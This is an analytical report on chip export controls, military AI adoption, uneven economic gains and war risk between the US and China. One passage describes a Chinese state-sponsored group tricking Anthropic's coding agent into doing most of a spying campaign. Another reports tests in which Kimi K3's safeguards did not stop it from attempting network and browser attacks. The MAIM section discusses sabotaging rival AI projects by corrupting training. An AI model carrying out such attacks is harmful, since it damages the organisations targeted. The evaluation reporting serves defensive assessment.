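A command system also needs surprisingly few chips. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, is among the largest, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression, the model needs

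2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory. An H200 has 0.141 terabytes, so ten chips can just hold the model and two ordinary eight-chip servers can run it. Ten thousand H200s could run about 600 copies, each serving many users. That is around 1 per cent of the restricted chips that SemiAnalysis thinks have ended up in China. If that estimate is even roughly right, export controls can't keep capable models out of Chinese headquarters, though they can limit how many agents the armed forces run at once.

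### Kimi K3 and cyber operations

Frontier models matter most clearly in cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group broke into only a few of its targets, and its operators had to check the results because the model invented some of them.

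Chip controls could not have prevented this campaign, because the group was using a model from Anthropic, an American company, over the internet. But Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. Open-weight models remove that protection, because the developer cannot monitor or stop someone who runs a copy privately.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how much an attacker could do with Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Another was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) published the results in July, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights.

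| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, which reached step 11 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The two institutes concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

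The results are preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The institutes had switched off the safeguards around the closed models, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests. The institutes based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on the browser test alone, which makes it less certain than the other models' ratings.

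Repeated attempts can make up for some of the difference. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent,

about the same as for one attempt by the best closed models. Real defenders would have ten chances to notice, though. Repetition also helps less with tasks that a model cannot do at all, and Kimi K3 never gained full control in the browser test.

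Extra attempts cost little. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $46 with GLM-5.2. A hundred thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost $4.6 million, which a large state could easily afford. A compute shortage would restrict such a state mainly by delaying the stronger models that can succeed where Kimi K3 fails.

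Estimates of that delay vary. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that Kimi K3's general abilities are at least four months behind, and probably six. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the gap is down to weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. The cyber tests support the longer estimates.

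Compute also matters for cyber defence. An attacker needs only one way in, but a defender has to check and repair all its software. A country that can run many more AI agents can check more of that software.

Military research may eventually depend on compute even more. If AI agents could do most of the work of designing sensors, materials or weapons, a shortage of compute would slow a rival's weapons research too. This argument assumes that AI will be more capable than it is today and that the shortage would reach the rival's weapons laboratories, which a government can protect as it protects its headquarters. China's main nuclear-weapons laboratory has been on a US blacklist since 1997, yet The Wall Street Journal found in 2023 that it was still obtaining American chips.

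### From a new model to one that soldiers use

A better model gives an army no advantage until its staff can use it. The model has to run on secure networks and connect to the army's own data, lawyers have to agree terms with the supplier, and soldiers have to learn when to trust the model.

The Pentagon announced in December 2025 that it would add Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work. Grok and ChatGPT joined the portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Grok's eight-month wait was longer than most estimates of the American lead over China in AI.

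Users can also have a model on the portal without getting its full abilities. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's impression, and the Pentagon was already training some sailors to build agents. But a twelvefold difference in speed would matter more than a gap of several months between models.

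An army's lead in the models it actually uses is

d + f₂ − f₁

where d is how far the rival's models trail, f₂ is how long the rival takes to field a new model, and f₁ is how long the leader takes. If China trails by six months but fields models in two, while the United States takes eight, the lead is zero. If the United States then cut its delay to four months, it would gain four months, more than the three that strict chip controls might add to China's delay in 2027.

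The two-month figure for China is an assumption. A Chinese unit can install an open-weight model on an isolated network without negotiating with the model's developer, which should save time, but secrecy, poor data and cautious commanders could easily add more time than this saves.

### The Pentagon's penalty on Anthropic

A government can also deprive its armed forces of a model that its own companies make. Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, as Vincent reported in October 2026. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused.

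The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that the government normally reserves this authority for foreign adversaries, and that the decision endangered a $200 million contract. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. This resembles the joint threats that dominant states make against foreign firms, because refusing one demand put unrelated sales at risk. Anthropic valued its restrictions more than the access it stood to lose, so the threat failed and the government carried it out.

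The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model shut down during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its views, and blocked the order to contractors. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Seventeen former national-security officials asked the full court to rehear the case. It had not yet decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) examined the request.

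On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude only in early October, about a month late, because so many systems relied on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called relying on a single model a mistake and said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. But he was defending the department's decision, and no public test compares the models' performance in military work.

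The dispute probably did only modest direct harm to the American military, because the United States has several companies with models of similar quality. A country with only one frontier developer would lose much more. The penalty may also have made other American companies more likely to accept military terms, or to avoid classified work that could expose the rest of their business to punishment.

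### Which attacks could the controls help to deter?

Chip controls can contribute to deterrence by denial only if the attack needs compute that the attacker can't get elsewhere or take from civilian users.

American chip controls would do little to deter an invasion or a mass attack with missiles and drones. The attacker's weapons run guidance software on small chips, and its headquarters need only a few servers. Defeating such an attack depends on the defender's supply of radars, missiles, mines and drones. China's mineral controls affect that supply directly, since American missile-defence radars need gallium. When the aim is to defeat an attack, China's restrictions may do more military harm than America's.

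The controls could do more against an attack that depends on a technical breakthrough, such as a new way of finding submarines, if making that breakthrough took vast numbers of AI agents. No one has yet shown that military research works this way. A government that expected this would have a strong reason to deny its rivals compute years in advance.

With today's AI, the case for denying a rival access is strongest for cyber attacks. If China's best models trail by four to seven months, American and allied defenders have that long to use the leading closed models to find and repair security flaws before a comparable open-weight model appears. The repairs still protect systems after the lead has gone, but only if the companies that run hospitals, power grids and telephone networks install them in time. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited unpatched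 systems, default passwords and exposed services, which defenders can fix without AI.

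## Could uneven economic gains from AI shift the balance of power?

Even if a chip shortage never weakens a rival's armed forces, AI could still change the balance of power by making some economies grow faster than others. Only the difference in growth matters, so if AI added two percentage points a year to growth in both the United States and China, both would be richer but their relative size would hardly change. Estimates based on today's AI imply differences small enough that a rival could offset them by spending slightly more of its income on defence. One state could pull away from the rest only if AI became far more capable and other states failed to copy it.

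### How AI could raise growth

AI raises output when it takes over tasks or helps people finish them faster. Daron Acemoglu's low estimate for ten years comes from a single multiplication:

4.6% of tasks × 14.4% average cost saving ≈ 0.66%

In November 2025 Anthropic used much the same method and got a far higher result. It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI, and found an average time saving of about 80 per cent. If the whole US economy adopted such models within ten years, annual labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points.

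That estimate leaves out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the conversation. Anthropic notes that randomised trials found smaller savings of 14 to 56 per cent, and sometimes a loss. According to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, an article by the software vendor Gend, Anthropic later cut the estimate to about 1.0 point to allow for tasks the model gets wrong. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that models stop improving for ten years, which is very unlikely.

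AI could also speed up research, and new ideas can make every worker more productive. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, expect this effect to be small by 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1 per cent, because researchers still have to build equipment and run physical experiments. They consider this estimate a likely lower bound, since their model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

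The largest growth forecasts depend on AI and robots being able to do workers' jobs. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there are too few workers to use them all. If machines could do the workers' jobs too, an economy could build its own labour force. Doubling the machines could then double output, and part of that output would go into building more machines.

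Tasks that still need people would slow this down. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's output in one task is a poor substitute for human work in another. In a simplified version of their model with labour alone, if AI did a fifth of all work at no cost, output would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.2)² ≈ 1.56

or 56 per cent, and further improvement at those same tasks would add nothing. (The power of 2 follows from the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that they chose.)

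Their full model covers the United States to 2030. AI makes output 1.6 per cent higher in the modest scenario, 8.3 per cent in the substantial one and 32 per cent in the extreme one, where annual growth reaches 15 per cent. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed groups including economists, AI company staff and skilled forecasters, and found a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth, compared with standard forecasts of about 2 per cent. Most respondents therefore expected an outcome much closer to the modest scenario than to the extreme one.

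### How much would faster growth change relative size?

If two economies grow at rates g₁ and g₂, the first gains on the second over ten years by a factor of

((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))¹⁰

With Anthropic's original estimate and 2 per cent growth otherwise, this is (1.038 / 1.02)¹⁰, or about 1.19. The table gives the result for several estimates, including one from RAND, whose simulations suggest that an economy that embraces AI agents could grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent becomes a gain of about 1 per cent of output once firms add equipment to match.

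| Estimate | Faster economy | Slower economy | Relative gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% a year | 2% a year | 1% |
| Anthropic, allowing for errors | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| Anthropic, original | 3.8% | 2% | 19% |
| RAND, AI agents | 5.8% | 2% | 44% |
| Explosive growth | 20% | 4% | 4.2 times as large |

The first four rows assume that one country gets the whole benefit and the other gets none, so they overstate the likely shift. If the slower country adopted AI half as successfully, the relative gain under Anthropic's original estimate would be 9 per cent instead of 19.

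Copying matters even more when growth is fast. If the slower economy in the last row also began to grow at 20 per cent, but a year later, the leader would be 15 per cent larger relative to its rival than at the start, and the relative gap would then stop widening. A fourfold gap opens only if the rival fails to copy the leader for the full ten years.

### Could one state outgrow the rest of the world?

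A short delay could matter far more if growth itself kept accelerating. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Suppose k = 0.001 and the world initially produces 100 units of output. One bloc produces 60 units and initially grows at 6 per cent a year, while the other produces 40 units and grows at 4 per cent. After 15 years, the larger bloc produces 600 units and the smaller one 100, so the larger bloc's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. With constant growth rates, it would have risen only to 67 per cent. The equation gives infinite output for the larger bloc less than two years later, so it can describe only a limited period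 before something else, such as limited energy or materials, slows growth.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade with each other and grow faster. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. It suggests that AI could raise the United States above that level, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

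That comparison is generous, because the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share only about tripled between 1700 and 1870, from 3 to 9 per cent. If US output grew by a similar factor relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would produce just over half of world output, but that change took Britain 170 years. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, though, so a bloc could meet the condition today if its members stayed together.

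No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also be expensive. Forethought imagines output initially falling to a third of its previous level, but argues that a country whose economy doubles every year might accept that loss to gain lasting dominance.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach German workers to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks the most likely route is for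 the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls to outgrow authoritarian states. Those controls have a discouraging record so far, since Chinese models trail by months despite a large gap in compute.

Sytsma (2026) studies the same question in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* by simulating two competing blocs. The leader starts ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. Each lead can fade as the follower catches up, or strengthen the others. For example, wider use of AI can produce data that improves the models, and higher income can pay for more data centres.

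In about 20 per cent of the 4,000 simulations, the leader's advantage faded. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the rest, the leader pulled ahead slowly, and the income gap averaged about 30 per cent after 20 years.

These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the model's parameters evenly from deliberately wide ranges, and some parameters have no historical evidence behind them. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under control. It is more useful for showing what causes extreme gaps. In 96 per cent of the simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, better AI directly accelerated the leader's further progress in AI. In most of the others, the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware and took longer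 to develop, which gave the follower more time to respond. The case for expecting permanent dominance therefore depends mainly on recursive self-improvement.

### Does invention or adoption decide who gains?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The free world must prevail*, from his series *Situational Awareness*, argues that inventing advanced AI first could give a country a large economic and military lead. In his account, AI would automate research and then, through robots, physical work. Growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and within a decade at most the leader's economy would be far larger than those of its rivals. Its robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

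The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in past industrial revolutions, technologies such as electricity and computers changed the balance of power by spreading through many industries over decades. In his account, countries gained most if they had enough ordinary engineers to put these technologies to use. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because its many mechanical engineers spread machine-based manufacturing across the economy. Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, yet American companies adopted computers more widely and Japan never overtook the United States.

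Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, and each outcome has other possible causes, such as America's natural resources or Japan's financial crisis in the 1990s. AI could also differ from electricity in two ways that favour the country that invents it. If AI can adapt itself to each company, a shortage of engineers will matter less. Developers can also withhold their best models, as can a government that controls the compute needed to run them.

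Ding's argument is more convincing for models at today's level. A lead of several months in models matters little while many companies take years to use any model well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that this will stay true even as AI becomes much more capable. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how quickly people and organisations change.

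Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and so would a reform that halved testing time. Both together would cut it to four. Two countries with the same AI could therefore gain very different amounts, depending on their regulators, hospitals and courts. Kapoor and colleagues regard such obstacles as things to reform rather than fixed limits.

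Narayanan and Kapoor take recursive self-improvement seriously but think AI has advanced much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote, though stronger models have appeared since. If AI could run a research laboratory by itself, inventing better AI would no longer have to wait for most human institutions to change, but selling the laboratory's products to hospitals, banks and armies still would. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay, notes that safety-critical fields have adopted AI decades after its invention.

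### What 2026 data show

AI investment has surged in the United States, but AI has so far had only a small effect on productivity there. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that spending on data centres has climbed sharply and that use of AI is growing fast. Yet most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. Building data centres adds to output straight away, whether or not AI later raises productivity, so growth figures during a construction boom are a poor guide to AI's lasting effect.

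Evidence on China's AI investment and research is easier to find than evidence on its productivity. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The private figure understates China's effort, because the Chinese state spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. Chinese organisations now employ about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 per cent for American organisations. To meet its income target for 2035, China needs average growth of nearly 4.2 per cent a year despite a shrinking workforce, so it has a strong reason to push companies to adopt AI.

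Politics may cause the United States and China to gain unequally from AI. Local opposition to data centres has grown in the United States, and large job losses could lead voters to demand limits on AI. China's government can support AI more steadily, although telling companies to adopt it doesn't ensure that they use it well.

Europe's problem is that few companies use AI heavily. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 companies in late 2025, 27 per cent did not use AI and only 7 per cent used it significantly. Adoption also varies by country, with Danish businesses eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI. Stricter employment laws may slow adoption further in Europe, but they could also prevent some of the unemployment and political conflict that fast automation might cause.

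Poorer countries have little of the AI industry, and AI can do less of the work in their economies. High-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people but produce 87 per cent of notable AI models, by World Bank figures, and low-income countries host less than 0.1 per cent of shared commercial data centre capacity. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined employment data for 141 countries with estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could affect. By this measure, Europe and Central Asia were 50 per cent more exposed to AI than sub-Saharan Africa. The measure also predicted how much people in each country used AI.

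Exposure to AI can bring losses as well as gains, and a country can be exposed through its workers abroad. Tajikistan has few jobs that AI could affect, but Murugan and colleagues report that money sent home by Tajik workers in Russia equals 37 per cent of Tajikistan's economy. If AI reduced those workers' wages, Tajikistan would lose income even if it had not adopted AI itself.

The International Monetary Fund paper *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) used a model of the world economy that accounts for countries' exposure to AI, readiness to adopt it and access to the technology. It estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access in poor countries would probably not close the gap. On this evidence, AI is more likely to widen the gap between rich and poor states than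 to settle the contest between the United States and China, which both have advanced models and large industries that can use them.

### Who keeps the gains?

A country can adopt AI widely and still send much of the benefit abroad. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models a small economy whose companies replace local workers with AI agents from foreign suppliers. The country has to pay for the agents with export earnings. If only local services use them, total spending at home is

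output of tradable goods / (a + b × m)

where a is the share of spending that goes on tradable goods, b is the share that goes on the services, and m is the fraction of the services' revenue that goes to foreign AI suppliers. Suppose tradable output is 30, a is 0.3 and b is 0.4. Without foreign agents, spending is 30 / 0.3 = 100. If a tenth of the services' revenue goes abroad, it falls to 30 / 0.34, or about 88.

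This loss occurs when wages have already fallen as far as workers will accept, so the people AI replaces leave paid work instead of moving to other jobs. The services become cheaper, so residents may be able to consume more even though the country earns less. Exporters fare better than local services because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents.

How much a country gains from AI agents depends heavily on how the buyer and the supplier divide the saving. If the supplier takes 15 per cent of it, the price of an agent can't fall below 15 per cent of the cost of human work, however cheap the agent is to run. Using Brazil's economy as a reference, Levy Yeyati calculates that if suppliers take more than about 15 per cent, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's output at constant prices. For exporters the threshold is about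 66 per cent. The calculation relies on economic accounts from before generative AI, and nobody has measured the share suppliers actually take. Competition should reduce that share, especially if companies can run open-weight models themselves. A second supplier of AI can therefore protect a country's income as well as reduce its exposure to threats.

Governments can also tax foreign AI services. In Levy Yeyati's model, if agents cost almost nothing to run, the supplier bears nearly all of such a tax because its price is far above its costs. But a powerful government may object to a tax on its companies. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

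Countries can also share in the gains by owning part of the AI companies. The Emirati state-owned investment firm MGX is a partner of OpenAI and SoftBank in Stargate, a venture to build data centres, so the United Arab Emirates may profit from AI that Americans develop. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that income from foreign-owned AI leaves the country, which affects residents as if autonomous AI systems had kept the money.

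Ownership of capital matters inside the leading countries too. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises output by 32 per cent and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If output without AI is 100, total wages fall from 60 to about 59 (0.45 × 132). Owners of capital would receive the entire gain, so a government that relied on taxing wages would get little extra money for either defence or unemployed workers. Anthropic's Jack Clark anticipates large new revenues from growth in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), but the state would collect them only if it also taxed profits or consumption.

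### From wealth to military power

A state with a smaller economy can match a richer rival's military spending by devoting a larger share of its output to defence, but only up to a point. Consider two rivals with economies of equal size that each spend 3 per cent of output on defence. If AI makes one economy 19 per cent larger, the other can match its spending by raising its own share to about 3.6 per cent. Many governments have made larger changes than that. If the first economy becomes 4.2 times as large, the other would have to spend about 12.5 per cent, which few states have sustained for long outside a major war. With relative growth on the scale of Anthropic's estimates, the balance of power therefore depends largely on how much governments choose to spend, while explosive growth in one economy could leave its rival unable to keep up.

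Total output is also a poor measure of what a state can spend. In the nineteenth century China's economy was far larger than Britain's, yet Britain defeated it in both Opium Wars. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that power depends on net resources, or what remains after a country has paid to produce its wealth, look after its people and keep order at home. He roughly estimated net resources by multiplying total output by output per person, and found that this predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than standard measures of gross resources.

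With a constant population, Beckley's measure grows with the square of output, so a relative gain of 19 per cent in output becomes a gain of 42 per cent in the measure (1.19² ≈ 1.42). But output per person indicates net resources only if richer countries spend a smaller share of their income on basic costs, and AI could weaken that link. In Korinek's extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in cognitive occupations is unemployed. Supporting them would count as a cost in Beckley's terms, but his formula would reflect only the rise in output.

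The measure also depends on how one compares prices. With rounded 2025 figures, the United States scores about ten times as high as China at market exchange rates, but only a little over twice as high after adjusting for China's lower prices. The adjusted figure is probably more accurate for soldiers' pay and domestically made weapons, and the market-rate figure for imported technology.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how artificial general intelligence could affect competition between the United States and China. It identifies five mechanisms:

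- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the technology

Some of these mechanisms can work against the leader. A country that developed such AI first could be the first to lose control of it, or could suffer unrest over lost jobs while its rival adopted the technology more slowly. Even the first mechanism is not automatic. CNAS argues that a state would have to apply the AI to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this may sometimes be impossible.

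Economic gains are even harder to convert into military power when private companies hold the wealth. Amazon alone invested about $100 billion in 2025, more than most states spend on their security, according to CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen. Amazon spent that money on data centres. A state can tax the profits and hire the engineers, but it needs shipyards, trained crews and years of construction to turn the extra income into a larger navy.

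The rising cost of military staff has left less money for new equipment, and Lonergan and Jensen think AI could help by replacing some of those staff. They still favour restraint in American foreign policy because they think a rival's gains matter only if large enough to threaten the United States itself. Nuclear weapons make that threshold high for an attack on American territory, but it is lower for an attack on a distant ally, where the outcome may depend on how many ships, missiles and aircraft each side can deploy.

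## Could an expected shift in power lead to war?

A state that expects to become much weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. AI could put a great power in this position by giving its rival a large and lasting advantage, and export controls on AI could help put it there. Nuclear weapons make a deliberate war between the United States and China a terrible choice for either, however quickly power shifts. The more likely danger is that one of them attacks the other's AI projects through sabotage or cyber attack, and the conflict then escalates.

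### Why a promise may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) offers reasons why states sometimes fail to reach one. The first is private information, because states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have reason to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its greater power later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this a preventive war, as opposed to a pre-emptive war against an imminent attack. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even if neither state has private information.

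A small model shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth one unit in every period, and each values a unit in the next period at d units today. A war would settle the matter for good, giving the winner the whole prize from then on and costing each side c. If the declining state has a chance p of winning, fighting now is worth

p / (1 − d) − c

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for this period. The declining state's chance of winning then falls to p′, and from then on its rival will give it only enough to stop it from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

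1 + d × (the larger of 0 and p′ / (1 − d) − c)

The table uses d = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

| Later chance of winning (p′) | Cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 3.7 | War |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 7 | −2 | 1 | Peace |

With a war cost of 1, the declining state fights if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.43.

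The war in the first row leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If the rival gave the declining state 0.4 units in every period, the transfers would be worth 4, as much as fighting. The rival would keep 0.6 a period, worth 6, whereas a war would bring it only 4. But after the shift the declining state could gain only 3 by fighting, so the rival could cut the transfer to 0.3 without provoking a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it doesn't believe a promise to keep giving it 0.4.

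The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.50 to 0.40 in two steps, with one period at 0.45 in between, it would do better to wait at each step, and there would be no war. A high enough cost of war, c, would also prevent war, however much power the state expected to lose. Once c exceeds 4, fighting is worth less than 1 to the declining state, and the rival can always offer 1 immediately.

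Denying AI to a rival could backfire in this way. Suppose AI would reduce China's chance of winning a war from 0.50 to 0.45 if it could buy chips freely, and to 0.40 if it couldn't. With a war cost of 1, chip controls would cause a war that would not otherwise happen. These numbers are illustrative, and the same reasoning can favour controls. If free access to chips would let China overtake the United States, the United States would be the declining state, and controls would reduce its incentive to fight. The effect of controls on the risk of war depends on who would decline without them, and how fast.

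### The oil embargo of 1941

Dale Copeland applies similar reasoning to trade in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that a state's choice between peace and war depends less on how much it trades now than on how much it expects to trade in the future. A state that needs imports and expects them to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace. If it expects to lose them, the same dependence gives it a reason to fight before it runs short.

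Japan in 1941 is one of Copeland's main cases. It bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. In July, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years. Meanwhile, American shipyards were building a much larger navy. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

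Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued that he meant to let some oil through, and that officials under Dean Acheson blocked it by refusing to release the money Japan needed to pay for it. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt did want to stop the oil, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded. If Anderson and Utley are right, the officials who ran the licensing system made American policy much harsher than the president intended, and Japan's leaders had no way of knowing that.

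Scholars also disagree about how much the oil embargo explains Japan's decision to go to war. Michael Barnhart traced the war to Japanese officers' long pursuit of self-sufficiency, which had led to conquest in China well before the embargo. Japan might have recovered its oil by withdrawing from China, but its army refused. Scott Sagan argued that Japan's leaders knew their chances in a long war were poor but thought giving in would be worse. The embargo therefore explains the timing of the attack better than it explains Japan's ambitions.

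Chips differ from oil in ways that make a repeat of 1941 less likely. A navy burns its oil, but a country under a chip embargo can keep using the chips it has, and China can also make some itself. Japan could hope to capture oilfields and use them, but chip factories, including Taiwan's, need a constant supply of foreign parts and materials. Also, no country had nuclear weapons in 1941. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, still finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel a desperation like Japan's.

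### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear weapons discourage war by making it enormously destructive, but they do much less to discourage sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

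The argument is that a state trying to gain sole dominance through superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. Its rivals would therefore try to disable the project, for instance by secretly corrupting a model's training or physically attacking a data centre. A state that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to state clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

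They describe two kinds of advantage a state might seek. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyber weapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would end nuclear deterrence as well, for example by revealing the position of every missile submarine.

The strategy also includes chip controls, but mainly to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track shipments, and the chips could transmit their location. The United States and China could both benefit from this system. Denying chips to China fits less well with MAIM, because the further China fell behind, the more reason it would have to sabotage American projects.

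Governments have considered attacks of this kind before. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

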